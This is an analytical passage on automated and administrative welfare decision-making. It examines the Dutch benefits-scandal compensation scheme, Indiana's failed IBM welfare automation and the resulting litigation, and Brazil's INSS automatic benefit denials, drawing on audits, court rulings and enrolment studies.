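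Repeated surveys can show changes in trust without people having to explain them. Statistics Netherlands (CBS) has published yearly figures since 2012. In 2025, 21% of people aged 15 and over trusted politicians and 25% trusted parliament, according to CBS's *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*. In 2019, before the pandemic and the cabinet's resignation, the figures were 30% and 40%.

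The timing makes it hard to blame the benefits scandal for this fall. These are the quarterly figures around the crisis, from CBS's *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*:

| Quarter | Event | Trust in politicians | Trust in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Before the pandemic | 28% | 38% |
| Spring 2020 | First lockdown | 44% | 58% |
| Late 2020 | First inquiry reports | 43% | 58% |
| Early 2021 | Cabinet resigns | 40% | 53% |
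| Spring 2021 | Coalition talks | 33% | 41% |
| Late 2022 | | 21% | 25% |

In the quarter when the cabinet resigned, more people trusted politicians than in any quarter of 2018 or 2019. Trust fell steeply in the following quarter, after a press photograph of a note from the coalition talks showed that negotiators had discussed a "position elsewhere" for Pieter Omtzigt, a member of parliament who had helped to expose the benefits scandal. This alternative explanation for the drop is therefore also partly connected to the scandal.

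The pandemic probably contributed more to the fall in trust than the benefits scandal did. Trust had risen in 2020 as people rallied behind the government, and some of the later fall was a return to normal. *Een longitudinale studie naar het afgenomen vertrouwen gedurende de coronapandemie* (Snel, Engbersen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of more than 50,000 people in up to five rounds. Trust in the national government dropped from 69% in April 2020 to 29% in September 2021, as discontent over Covid policy grew. The drop was about equally steep for people with and without a migration background. If the scandal had been the main cause, trust would probably have fallen more steeply among people with a migration background, whom the agency had singled out. However, the researchers did not measure opinions about the scandal, and few respondents had a non-Western background.

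Political events after 2021 make the figures even harder to interpret. Two more cabinets collapsed over asylum policy, in 2023 and 2025, and trust in politicians reached its record low in 2025.

Trust in civil servants followed a different course, falling from 46% in 2019 to about 43% in 2022 and returning to 47% in 2024 and 2025. Civil servants had sent the demands, so a general loss of faith in the administration should have shown up in these figures. Trust in the judiciary was 77% in 2022 and had risen slightly over a decade, despite the Council of State's part in the affair. The Dutch may have blamed politicians for what officials and judges did, or most may have judged officials by their own, better experiences, as Australians seem to have done. This cannot be settled from national figures because so few parents were affected. The benefits agency's yearly survey of claimants covers a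 more relevant group.

### Paying parents on their word

The cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected there to be several thousand. Eventually 44,000 people received compensation, usually at least €30,000 each, and those with larger losses could claim more. Parents could qualify if the agency had treated them with bias, applied the law too harshly, or wrongly labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

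Officials had to decide how to treat parents whose benefit the agency had cut for not replying to its letters. Many of these parents said that no letter had arrived. In CAF investigations, staff had written to parents individually and kept no central record of the letters. The compensation office reasonably assumed that the records of the automated mailings were also incomplete. Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed's *De informatiehuishouding van Toeslagen* describes repeated signs that the agency had kept incomplete files and struggled to find documents, and the compensation office's systems held only letters sent from 2017 onwards.

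The office therefore accepted a parent's word that no letter had come if it could not find a copy, and treated the cut as biased. The finance ministry explained this rule in a letter to parliament on 17 March, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), and called the policy deliberately generous. The rule had broad support in parliament.

A generous rule can be right even when many claims are false. Suppose that refusing a real victim is four times as bad as paying someone who is not a victim, and that a given parent has probability p of being a victim. Refusing then has an expected harm of 4p and paying has an expected harm of 1 − p, so paying is better whenever p is above one in five. A low threshold was easy to defend in 2020, given what the state had done to these families and that it had lost many of their papers. But officials had an easy way to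 find out more about p, which this argument assumes they lacked.

### The letters in the database

The agency had kept a database of its automated mailings all along and still used it in its daily work. Auditdienst Rijk, the government's internal auditor, examined the database in *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026). The auditors sampled 130 parents whom the office had compensated because of missing letters or replies, mostly ten to twelve from each benefit year. The database recorded an information letter to all 130 and a reminder to 129. The remaining parent had sent an incomplete reply and received a different follow-up. The auditors found no letters returned as undeliverable.

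If the auditors had drawn a simple random sample, a result of 130 out of 130 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the database lacked a letter for fewer than about 2.3% of such parents. They sampled by year, so the figure is approximate, but the rule's central assumption was clearly wrong for the automated letters.

According to the files, about a third of the 130 parents had said at the time that they had replied to letters they received. Fifty-six had objected, and in just over half of those cases the agency fully considered the objection and still found an overpayment, of €4,000 on average. These parents had been able to make their case, but the compensation office paid them anyway because it could not find the letters.

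Some of the evidence favours the parents. The database shows that ten parents had supplied information and the agency still cut their benefit. Others replied after the agency had closed the database for that year. The auditors did not judge who was a victim. Their sample covered only people compensated over letters and replies, so it cannot be used to calculate a total for the whole scheme.

On 15 June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients were not victims, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the sources said politicians and senior officials knew of the database, blocked its use and feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again. If NRC is right, the state paid at least €600 million to people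 who did not qualify. About 34,000 parents were recognised on grounds of bias, and NRC's figure would equal nearly three-fifths of that group.

In March 2023, Auditdienst Rijk's *Managementletter 2022 Toeslagen* (2023) had already warned that wrongful payments and debt cancellations could accumulate. The ministry acknowledges that staff had called it implausible that so many letters had never gone out, and that one employee had pointed to records of sent letters. Managers judged each warning against the existing policy, which treated a missing letter as proof, and nearly always reaffirmed that policy. The ministry maintains that it received no concrete sign of a reliable database until the summer of 2024.

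### The ministry's reply

The Ministry of Finance did not explicitly deny NRC's findings at first, saying only that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. By July, Palmen was calling the newspaper's account incorrect or incomplete. In a letter of 3 July, the ministry argued that a missing reply was never a ground for compensation in itself. It was one possible sign of bias, as were excessive demands for documents or a refusal over the slightest irregularity. A parent who had received every letter might still qualify for another reason.

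That is a serious objection to NRC's number, because once the office had accepted a parent's claim about the letters, it did not look for other kinds of bias. Some of the 20,000 may therefore be real victims whose other grievances nobody examined. But the ministry cannot show that NRC is wrong, because it did not record which circumstances led to each finding of bias.

The ministry's reply is weaker where it says that the database shows only that a standard letter went out, and not whether or how a parent responded. The auditors found that the database also holds the responses parents returned on the standard form, which staff entered twice to catch errors. Palmen herself thinks it unlikely that these responses went missing. But responses that parents handed in at a counter or sent in another form may well be absent.

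On 24 June 2026 a court ruled on a claim by the children of a woman whom the state had recognised as a victim, partly on the basis of her own account. Her family had already received €718,250. The state used letter records from the database in its defence, and the court found no unlawful conduct because the agency had sent letters and received no reply. Eerenberg (2026) responds in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg* that a civil court does not decide who counts as a victim under the scheme, and that treating a missing letter as grounds for compensation had been a political choice. By the end of June the state had used the records in eight civil cases and found letters in all of them. However, people who sue are not typical recipients, and the family can appeal.

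The ministry will not reassess anyone or reclaim the money. In February it had told parliament that the database was accurate and complete. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) explains that the ministry did not want to take away the confidence it had given parents, or wrongly label them again. There is a good case for this, because parents had relied on a promise and a second wave of demands from the same tax authority could do more harm than the money is worth. But that argument applies only to payments already made, and does not explain why officials kept making new ones after they had learned of the database.

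### Visible fairness and accuracy

The compensation scheme gave parents much of what the original system had denied them. Officials listened to each parent and gave weight to what they heard. The experiments on procedural justice suggest that people value this for its own sake. Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure also include accurate information and a way to correct errors, and the scheme did badly on both. Its designers treated checking the state's records as a sign of distrust, although a check can also help a parent. The ten parents who had supplied information and still lost benefit would have had better proof of mistreatment with the database.

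Anti-fraud officials counted the money they recovered but did not find out how many honest parents had paid it. The compensation office, which wanted parents to feel believed, also did not find out how many had a valid claim. In both cases, people inside the organisation pointed out the omission, but their superiors kept to the policy.

Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays NRC's finding that ignoring the warnings contributed to delays in helping real victims. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had asked for compensation for additional losses, such as a lost home or job, and about 3,300 had received it. The ministry estimated that its original committee for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear the queue, and now aims to finish by the end of 2027 with simplified procedures.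 The delay had other causes, including repeated changes to the rules, and nobody has calculated how much of it came from paying people who did not qualify.

No one has shown that the generous rule restored trust, which was one of its purposes, and it may have reduced trust. Already in March 2021, one respondent to Kanne and Driessen's survey found it incomprehensible that people with no right to compensation were getting it. If NRC's report spreads that view, parents whom the agency did ruin may face suspicion again. The national figures for 2025 are too early to show any such effect.

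In September 2026 Ceulemans, a member of parliament, asked the government to stop all payments that officials had not first checked against the letter records (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026). The state already consults the records for new applications, objections and court cases. It may therefore refuse a parent who applies now on the same facts for which it paid an earlier applicant €30,000.

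## Indiana's automated welfare offices, a natural experiment

Indiana automated welfare processing in 59 of its 92 counties and then stopped the expansion, leaving 33 counties for comparison. Economists could therefore estimate a similar kind of loss to the one in Australia, where testimony could not show how many people gave up claiming benefits after a false debt.

### What IBM changed

In December 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels, who had called Indiana's welfare system "America's worst", signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. The contract covered food stamps, cash aid for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Officials wanted less fraud, lower costs and easier access. In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014), the Indiana Court of Appeals cited analysts who had found that clients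 were making more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices a year.

Under the old system, each caseworker looked after a set of families and guided them through their claims in person. In the automated counties, people applied online or by phone. About 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to private call centres, where they took tasks from a computerised queue, so a caller reached a different person each time. State officials still made the final decision on eligibility.

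In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) use court documents and Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* to describe what happened after Indiana automated its welfare offices. Because the new system was paperless, clients had to resubmit every document the offices held only on paper. The number of unprocessed or lost documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Staff often assumed mistakes were the client's fault and treated them as a refusal to cooperate. One woman lost her Medicaid because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had phoned the call centre to explain. Some workers fell so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their work look on time.

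The ACLU of Indiana, a civil liberties group, sued the state in 2008. By its account, officials asked for as many as 20 to 30 documents, rejected an application if one was missing, and sent a letter saying only that the person had "failed to cooperate". In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously held that these notices explained too little to satisfy due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. The court still allowed the state to refuse food stamps to applicants who had in fact failed to cooperate. The ACLU's lawyer told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the problem had persisted after the state modified the system.

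### Separating automation from the recession

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May. Wu and Meyer compared the change in the automated counties with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after count would be misleading because a recession was increasing demand for food stamps at the same time.

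Suppose a county has 1,000 people on food stamps when its office is automated, and over the next year the rolls in the comparison counties grow by 10%. Without automation, the county should have had about 1,100 recipients by the end of the year. If it has only 935, automation has left it with 165 fewer recipients than it would otherwise have had, a 15% reduction, even though its rolls have fallen by only 65.

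Wu and Meyer estimated the average effect with this equation:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + δD + population controls + error

D is 1 in a county after automation and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as in poverty, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all of Indiana at once. The remaining difference, δ, measures the effect of automation if enrolment in automated and non-automated counties would otherwise have moved in parallel.

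That assumption is plausible here. Food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years, through more than one recession, and enrolment in each wave of automated counties tracked the comparison counties until IBM's system arrived. Most of the estimate comes from comparing automated counties with counties that never changed, and only about a tenth comes from differences in when counties were automated. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, which resembled none of the automated ones. They got similar results when they dropped 26 badly flooded counties, and when they added counties just across the state border to the comparison group.

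Wu and Meyer also looked at programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security pensions and in Medicare, the health insurance for older people, hardly changed. Supplemental Security Income, for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2–3%. They suggest that caseworkers may once have told their clients about it, but the fall could also mean the comparison is slightly inaccurate.

The main weakness is statistical precision. Indiana introduced IBM's system in whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties may have shared other shocks. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year falls in food stamps and TANF were significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in Medicaid was no longer significant.

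### Who lost their benefits

Enrolment fell in all three programmes, but by very different amounts. In the table, the exit rate is the share of recipients who leave each month, and its rise is an average over the three years after automation.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Fall in enrolment after one year | Rise in monthly exit rate | Gap four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
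| TANF | 6 months | 24% | 1.05 percentage points | None |
| Food stamps | 6–12 months | 15% | 0.74 percentage points | 3% (not significant) |
| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% | 0.04 percentage points (not significant) | 2% |

Entry rates dropped by similar amounts in all three programs, so most of the difference comes from people leaving. A TANF family had to prove its eligibility twice as often as a Medicaid patient and report every change in income between reviews, which gave the new system more chances to lose a document or reject a form.

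TANF families are also poorer on average, and might have coped less well. Wu and Meyer tested this by following people who had been on all three programmes before automation. Over three years, their enrolment in TANF fell by 11.5%, in food stamps by 4.2% and in Medicaid by almost nothing. Since these were the same people, the programmes' renewal rules must explain most of the difference.

Automation tended to screen out better-off people at application and poorer people at renewal. Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records of nearly three million recipients to their tax records to see how well off they had been beforehand. After automation, new food stamp recipients had 8.9% lower past incomes and a 6.7% higher rate of disability than the comparison counties would predict, so the applicants who gave up or were refused had tended to be better off. People who left the programme at renewal had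 7.9% lower past incomes and a 5.1% higher rate of disability than the comparison predicted.

Wu and Meyer's explanation is that burdens drive away both the least needy, for whom a small benefit may not be worth the trouble, and the most needy, who find the process hardest to manage. The least needy are more common among first-time applicants and the most needy among people renewing. This could reconcile two earlier findings that seem to conflict. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo found that the burden of applying for food stamps left a needier group of recipients, while Tatiana Homonoff and Jason Somerville found the opposite for the burden of renewing.

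The people who remained on food stamps were slightly needier on average than before. An agency that checked only this average would conclude that its paperwork was directing help to the right people and miss the poor and disabled recipients who had dropped out at renewal.

Some of the people who lost benefits were probably not entitled to them, since the share of Indiana's food stamp cases that were overpaid fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The falls in enrolment are therefore not counts of wrongful denials. But better fraud detection would not obviously remove a disproportionate number of poor and disabled people at renewal, so the administrative burden probably accounts for much of the decline.

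### Why Medicaid did not fully recover

The state ended IBM's contract in December 2009 and moved to a "hybrid" system that kept much of the technology but brought back local offices and face-to-face help. TANF enrolment in the automated counties eventually caught up with the other counties. Because TANF has lifetime limits, most recipients leave the programme within a few years, and later families had never dealt with IBM's call centres.

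Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the system ended, and nobody has established why. Wu and Meyer leave the question to future research. Slow turnover may partly explain the gap. About 76% of Indiana's Medicaid recipients are still enrolled a year after joining, compared with 30% for TANF, so Medicaid replaces lost members more slowly. People who had been refused may also have stopped applying, like the Australian woman who would not go back to Centrelink. The gap is small enough, given shared regional shocks, that chance could account for some of it.

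Enrolment records don't show why people stayed away, so deciding between these explanations would require asking them. A mother who stops renewing because she thinks the office is unjust looks the same in the data as one who cannot get through on the phone. The study is strong evidence that administrative burden reduces take-up, but it did not measure perceived legitimacy. It also cannot show which burden mattered most, because the call centres, the document demands and the loss of personal caseworkers were introduced together.

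Other sources give some evidence of public discontent. In July 2009 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Indiana it had received numerous complaints from clients, lawyers, advocates and legislators' offices. When Governor Daniels cancelled the contract three months later, he conceded that the service's critics had been right. The complaints do not show how many people had stopped accepting the welfare agency's decisions, but there were enough of them for Daniels to reverse his own reform.

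### What the contract measured

The state and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The main question was whether IBM had committed a "material" breach, one serious enough to let the state end the contract for cause. The judges had to weigh the contract's performance indicators against its stated policy goals, the first of which was to provide "efficient, accurate and timely eligibility determinations".

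IBM consistently met 19 of 24 key indicators, including those for scanning documents and keeping the computer system available, but consistently missed those for processing claims on time. The penalty for missing an indicator was between $500 and $5,000, whatever the indicator measured. A separate set of accuracy metrics was to apply only once all 92 counties had the new system, so it never came into force.

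Judge David Dreyer ruled for IBM in July 2012 and awarded it about $52 million before interest, though Law360 (2012) also quotes him as saying, "Neither party deserves to win this case." The state had estimated that IBM processed at least 80,000 of a million applications late over 12 months. Dreyer weighed this against everything the state had gained, such as less fraud and an electronic filing system. He reasoned that the contract gave timeliness the same importance as the 19 indicators IBM met, because the penalties were identical. He also reasoned that IBM had made up for its failures by paying those penalties.

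His reasoning closely follows the contract's price list and shows the weakness of such a list. If every indicator counts equally, a scanned document can offset a family's late food stamps. The state's lawyers called the penalties tiny, but its officials had agreed to them.

A majority of the Court of Appeals reversed the decision in February 2014. The majority refused to weigh the number of benefits against the number of failures, and asked whether IBM had failed at the "heart of the contract", which they took to be its policy goals. They considered IBM's failure to provide timely services to poor people enough to show that it had.

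The Indiana Supreme Court, in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), agreed that the breach was material but rejected this reasoning. The contract said that the policy goals could not add to IBM's obligations, and the justices enforced that term. But it also listed eight standards for judging IBM's work, including its efforts to help the state achieve those goals and whether the state was reasonably satisfied. IBM executives had admitted that the state had grounds for dissatisfaction in 2009. The justices ruled that IBM's repeated failures were material when taken together, though no single one was decisive, and that paying penalties did not excuse them.

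The policy goals mattered in the final ruling because the contract's drafters had written them into the performance standards. If the goals had appeared only in the opening statement of purpose, the state would have had to rely more on the missed deadlines and its own dissatisfaction.

### IBM's defence and the damages

IBM argued that the state had designed the system and was now blaming its contractor. The contract required fewer face-to-face meetings, and the lack of them became the state's main complaint. On the day he announced the cancellation, Daniels himself called the project "a flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". A year earlier, the state had given IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. The head of the welfare agency told legislators in May 2008 that it was serving people faster than ever, but he described tens of thousands of unanswered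 calls in an email to IBM and called it "perhaps the worst performance I have ever seen in a call center".

In March 2009, the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that 21 of them matched no measure or standard in the contract and that another six concerned standards not yet in force. If IBM was right, three-quarters of the state's complaints were not covered by any contract standard then in force.

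IBM also blamed the recession and the floods of 2008, when the state moved about a third of the joint workforce to emergency claims. The courts found that the contract let IBM request new terms after a downturn and give notice of a natural disaster, and that it had done neither. Those findings settled who bore the risk, but not whether these events caused the delays. In Wu and Meyer's comparison, the recession affected both groups of counties, with similar trends in unemployment, so it is unlikely to explain the gap in enrolment by itself. It may still have overwhelmed a new system that would have coped better in a calmer year.

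The case then went back to Dreyer to calculate damages. He again awarded the state nothing, and the Supreme Court removed him from the case, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *IBM to appeal $78M breach of contract award to state*. His replacement, Judge Heather Welch, set the state's damages at $128 million in August 2017. IBM was still entitled to $49.5 million for equipment and subcontracts that the state had taken over, so after a further small adjustment it owed the state about $78.2 million. The state had paid IBM about $437 million.

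The Court of Appeals upheld the damages in 2018, and the Indiana Supreme Court did the same in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). The courts disagreed only about when interest on IBM's share began. In October 2019, after a rehearing, the justices set the date at 14 March 2018 (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019).

Justice Slaughter dissented on the damages. Nearly all of the $128 million was for the extra cost of the hybrid system, and he objected that IBM had never agreed to build one. The state had asked IBM to build it as extra work for extra pay, which he took as proof that the original contract did not include it. In his view, the award left the state better off than if IBM had kept its promises. His objection has merit even though IBM performed badly, because the hybrid system needed the staff and local offices that the original plan was designed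 to do without.

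## Brazil's automatic benefit decisions, judged by the share of claims closed

Brazil's national social security institute, the INSS, judged its automatic decisions by only one measure, the share of benefit claims that software decided without staff, whereas Indiana's contract set 24 key indicators for its automated welfare offices. The INSS handles retirement pensions, survivors' pensions, maternity pay and disability benefits. It had a practical reason to automate, because its workforce fell from 32,108 in 2019 to 18,574 in March 2026, according to written answers it gave the news outlet Agência Pública.

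INSS's own auditors concluded in *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios*, a report dated 6 January 2026, that automation did not ensure that people received the benefits they were entitled to.

### How software matches claims to scenarios

A person applies online or by phone, answers a set of questions and can attach documents. The software compares the answers with government records, mainly the national register of jobs and contributions. It then tags features of the claim, for example that a disability claimant is missing from the register of poor households. A "scenario" is a combination of tags, form answers and attachments. When a new claim fits a stored scenario, a tool called Workflow carries out the action that staff programmed for that scenario. It can pass the claim to a benefits system for a decision, ask for more documents or deny the claim immediately. Claims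 that fit no stored scenario go to staff. A second tool uses machine learning to find groups of similar claims that could become new scenarios.

An earlier audit by the federal comptroller's office (CGU), *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), found that Workflow registers whether the claimant has put a file in a labelled slot but doesn't read the file. It ignores files that people upload under "other documents" or add later.

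The INSS auditors found that some people claiming a survivor's pension had answered that they had no proof of living with the person who died, but had then attached some. The automated workflow used the answer, and nobody opened the attachments. In other survivors' cases, the INSS wrote that the claimant's documents did not prove the relationship, although its software cannot assess documents.

Some automatic denials rest on a much better test. For retirement pensions, a simulator counts all periods of work on record or entered by the claimant as valid. Workflow denies the claim only if the person would still not qualify. According to CGU figures, this test produced about 242,000 of the 869,558 automatic denials in 2022. Its weak point is data entry. Some claimants attached proof of farm work or public service but didn't type the dates into the right field, so the simulator left those years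 out.

In other scenarios, a single answer decides the claim. Mothers can receive maternity pay only if they stop working during their leave, and from August 2022 Workflow denied anyone who answered no when asked about this. The CGU auditors thought claimants might read the question as asking about leaving their job for good. Denials on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and appeals against them from 259 to 5,181. In 2025 the INSS was using plainer wording, but its auditors still found two women who had answered no although the register showed they were off work. One applied again, and a member of staff granted her claim. The other turned out to be uninsured, so she was ineligible anyway.

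The INSS had 536 active scenarios for the benefits under audit and no document explaining what each one did. Its database listed only a code and a name for each. Nobody could therefore check the scenarios by hand, as an outsider could have done with Robodebt's averaging rule.

### Counting a denial like a grant

The indicator divides the number of claims that software decides by the number of claims people make. Denials count the same as grants. The INSS aimed to reach 55% by December 2025. In the first half of 2025, software decided 543,419 claims for the six types of benefit that the auditors covered, and denied 280,231 (52%) of them.

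Wrongful denials can raise the figure. Suppose software decides 50 out of 100 claims and wrongly denies one of them. If the claimant applies again and the software denies the new claim too, it has decided 51 out of 101 claims, or 50.5%. A correct decision the first time would have left the share at 50%. If staff handle the second claim instead, the share falls to 49.5%. The auditors found one person who had made ten claims in six months.

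Denials are also easier to automate, because some tags rule out an automatic grant but still allow an automatic denial. Automatic decisions rose from 490,264 in 2021 to 1,325,387 in 2022, and denials made up four-fifths of the increase. The CGU auditors suggested that the software had taken over denials that staff would have issued anyway. This probably explains most of the change, because automatic denials rose by 665,000 while total denials, automatic and manual, were only about 156,000 higher than they would have been at the 2021 rate. The overall share of denials rose from 51.6% to 54.5%.

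A 2021 law on digital government requires agencies to measure how satisfied people are with online services. The INSS auditors found no way of doing this for automatic decisions. The institute had announced a pilot scheme to check the accuracy of these decisions in March 2025, but the auditors had seen no results when they finished their tests. They recommended separate figures for grants, denials, repeat claims and reversals, which a corrected indicator would need.

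### The 261 denials

The auditors reviewed 261 automatic denials from January to June 2025: 60 for survivors' pensions, 60 for old-age pensions, 56 for a benefit paid to prisoners' families, 50 for maternity pay and 35 for pensions based on years of contributions. They did not explain how they chose the files within each group, or whether the group sizes reflected how common each type of denial was. Their percentages therefore describe these files and may not hold for all 280,231 denials.

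In 110 of the 261 cases, or 42%, the denial was based on a form answer that conflicted with the claimant's attachments or with official records. The same was true of 46 of the 60 survivors' pension claims. The 42% is approximate, because elsewhere the auditors report contradictions in only 37 of those 60 claims.

The form caused many of the contradictions. One person applied on behalf of an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form recorded that the applicant was a representative, but a later question was "What is your relationship to the deceased?" The representative truthfully answered that they were an adult child, and Workflow denied the claim because adult children do not normally qualify. The auditors noted that in such cases only an untrue answer would have led to a proper review. In another claim, someone answered that a one-year-old was legally emancipated, married or in public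 employment, and Workflow denied the pension on that basis. The auditors recommended setting a minimum age for that answer, which would have caught the mistake.

The worst form was for a special pension for children with congenital Zika syndrome, which the auditors examined separately. Families had to answer the question "Did you opt for B60?" without being told that B60 was the institute's internal code for the pension they were claiming. In 24 of 36 sampled denials, the family had answered no. The INSS told these families that it had denied their claims but not why. Its software decided 563 Zika claims in the half-year and denied 541 of them, and the institute's automation rules did not mention this pension.

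A conflicting answer does not prove that a denial was wrongful. The auditors concluded that, with correct answers, Workflow could have granted the claim, asked for documents or passed it to staff in the 110 cases. Of all 261 claimants, 78 applied again and 15 of them succeeded, all after staff reviewed their claims. The true number of wrongful denials is probably higher than 15, because 183 people did not reapply, although a few of the 15 may have become eligible only later. Nobody asked the 183 why they did not reapply. Some had no right to the benefit, and others may have given up.

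People who wanted to contest a denial had little information to use. Only 20 of the 261 files contained all the records that the INSS's general rules require, such as the periods of work it had counted. A separate rule for automatic denials allowed the INSS to leave out some of these records.

### The target and the queue

The share of automatic decisions reached 56% in May 2025, dropped to 38% in September and ended the year at 50%. INSS's *Relatório de Avaliação do Plano Anual de Ação 2025* (2026) counts this as a target met, because on 19 December the institute's governance committee lowered the December target from 55% to 50%. The stated reason was that a new computer system had changed which services the indicator covered. That may be a good reason to revise a target, but the committee already had eleven months of results when it lowered this one, so meeting it was not much of an achievement.

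Automation was supposed to shorten the wait for a decision, but over the same year the average age of pending claims rose from 77 to 96 days, against a target of 58.

A rise in the average age of pending claims does not prove that automation failed, partly because the average can rise without anyone waiting longer. Suppose ten claims are pending, five of them one day old and five 100 days old, with an average age of 50.5 days. If software settles the five new claims that evening, the average age of the rest is 100 days. The INSS reported that the average time to grant a benefit had fallen to about 35 days by October, which fits this pattern.

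Demand on the institute also grew by about 23% in the first ten months of 2025. New rules for a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled forced it to put some 660,000 claims on hold at one point. In October it ran out of funds for a programme that paid staff bonuses for extra reviews. Without automation, claims might have waited even longer, but Brazil has no comparison group without automation to test this, as Indiana had with its 33 untouched counties.

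Still, some of the queue came from the automation, because people whom Workflow denied filed new claims. In June 2026 the federal audit court, the TCU, found that the goals of shorter queues and faster decisions had been only partly met, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026).

People who appealed faced a separate queue, in which the number of rulings that had waited more than 180 days for the INSS to act on them rose from 206,533 in January 2025 to 267,764 in December, against a target of 88,349. The institute blamed a staff shortage and its bonus programme, which had not given these cases priority. The automation target counted quick denials but not delays in correcting them, which were measured by a different indicator.

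### Does software make fewer mistakes than staff?

The best evidence in favour of the software comes from an earlier audit by the TCU. The court found that 13.2% of the denials staff issued in 2023 were wrongful, compared with 10.94% of automatic denials from January to May 2024, according to the news agency Folhapress. Aroldo Cedraz, the judge in charge of the case, considered the volume of errors above the acceptable maximum. The combined error rate must lie between 10.94% and 13.2%, because the two rates are shares of separate groups. Imenes (2025), writing in the newspaper Correio da Manhã, mistakenly added them to get 24.14%.

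The decisions of INSS staff were a poor standard for judging the software. An earlier TCU report noted that the institute's own checks had found a high proportion of faulty decisions in 2019 and 2020, before the large expansion of automatic denials. Staff also told TCU auditors that management valued productivity much more than quality, and 40% said they usually worked beyond their hours to meet their own quotas.

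The INSS checks a random sample of staff decisions. In the last quarter of 2025 it completed 99.9% of the planned checks, well above its target, but only 83.8% of the decisions passed, against a target of 90.8%. So although the software closes claims too readily, handing every claim back to staff would leave the decisions to people under pressure to do the same.

The TCU's figures do not show that the software is more accurate than staff, because staff receive the harder claims. Suppose 5% of staff denials are wrongful when the claim is simple and 15% when it is hard. If 82% of the claims staff deny are hard, their overall rate of wrongful denials is 13.2%, the same as the TCU found. Their rate on simple claims would still be less than half the software's. A fair test would have staff and the software decide the same claims.

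The 10.94% may also be too low. The TCU found that a further 28.64% of automatic denials had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong decision. If at least one in twelve of those denials was wrongful, the software's error rate would be higher than the staff's. Folhapress gives no comparable figure for manual denials, which may also have had undetected errors.

The CGU data imply that people appealed against 5.8% of automatic denials from 2022 and 7.2% of manual ones. The lower rate for automatic denials could mean that the software made fewer mistakes, or that people who received an automatic denial preferred to file a new claim rather than appeal.

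### Faster pensions and smaller ones

Besides wrongly denying claims, automation can award people too little. When Workflow passes a pension claim on for approval, the benefits system counts only work periods with no unresolved problems in the register. An employer's data error can therefore remove years from the calculation. The claimant receives a pension quickly but has no chance to correct the record first.

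The INSS auditors compared 60 automatically granted pensions with the estimates claimants saw when they applied. The pension was lower than the estimate in 29 cases and higher in 20. In the most extreme case, the estimate was R$5,776 a month and the pension was R$2,539. The estimate counts all periods on record, including doubtful ones, so the lower amount may sometimes be correct. The auditors objected that the INSS had not told people about the missing periods or let them supply evidence.

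The TCU ruled in June 2026 that this model favours speed over the best benefit available to a claimant. Grupo JML reports that the court gave the INSS up to 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount while notifying claimants of any problem that, once resolved, could increase it. This remedy would keep most of the gain in speed, because a pensioner would get the first payment just as early and could argue about the missing years afterwards.

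The ruling also addresses a problem that complaints are unlikely to reveal. In the first half of 2025, only 1,294 people requested a review of an automatically granted pension. A woman who doesn't know that the INSS left out five years of her work has no reason to request one. She may be pleased that the institute answered so fast, but her satisfaction would be weak evidence that it had treated her fairly.

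### Harm without a measure of trust

The harm in Brazil is well documented in individual cases. Children lost survivors' pensions, or had to wait for them, because an adult had misread a question, and people filed the same claim repeatedly. Cedraz, quoted by Imenes, pointed out that a wrongful denial can threaten a family's subsistence.

We can only infer a loss of trust from this. The auditors listed damage to the institute's image among the consequences of the faults they found, but they did not survey claimants. A survey in 2025 would have been hard to interpret anyway, because police were investigating unauthorised deductions that associations had taken from people's benefits. The deductions were better known than Workflow and could also have reduced trust in the institute. The INSS called this one of the most sensitive moments in its history and rewrote its public communications in response.

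The 78 people who reapplied continued to deal with the INSS, unlike the Australian woman who refused to go back to Centrelink. They may still have had some confidence that the institute would correct its mistake, or they may have reapplied only because nobody else could pay them the benefit.

The evidence on normative legitimacy is firmer, because the software broke the institute's own rules. When official records neither confirm nor contradict the years of farm work a person claims, staff must look for further evidence and may ask for documents. The INSS auditors found nine rural claims that Workflow had denied without this step. Two of the claimants would have had enough years for a pension if they had been able to prove them. Those denials were illegitimate by Beetham's test of following established rules, even if the claimants accepted them.

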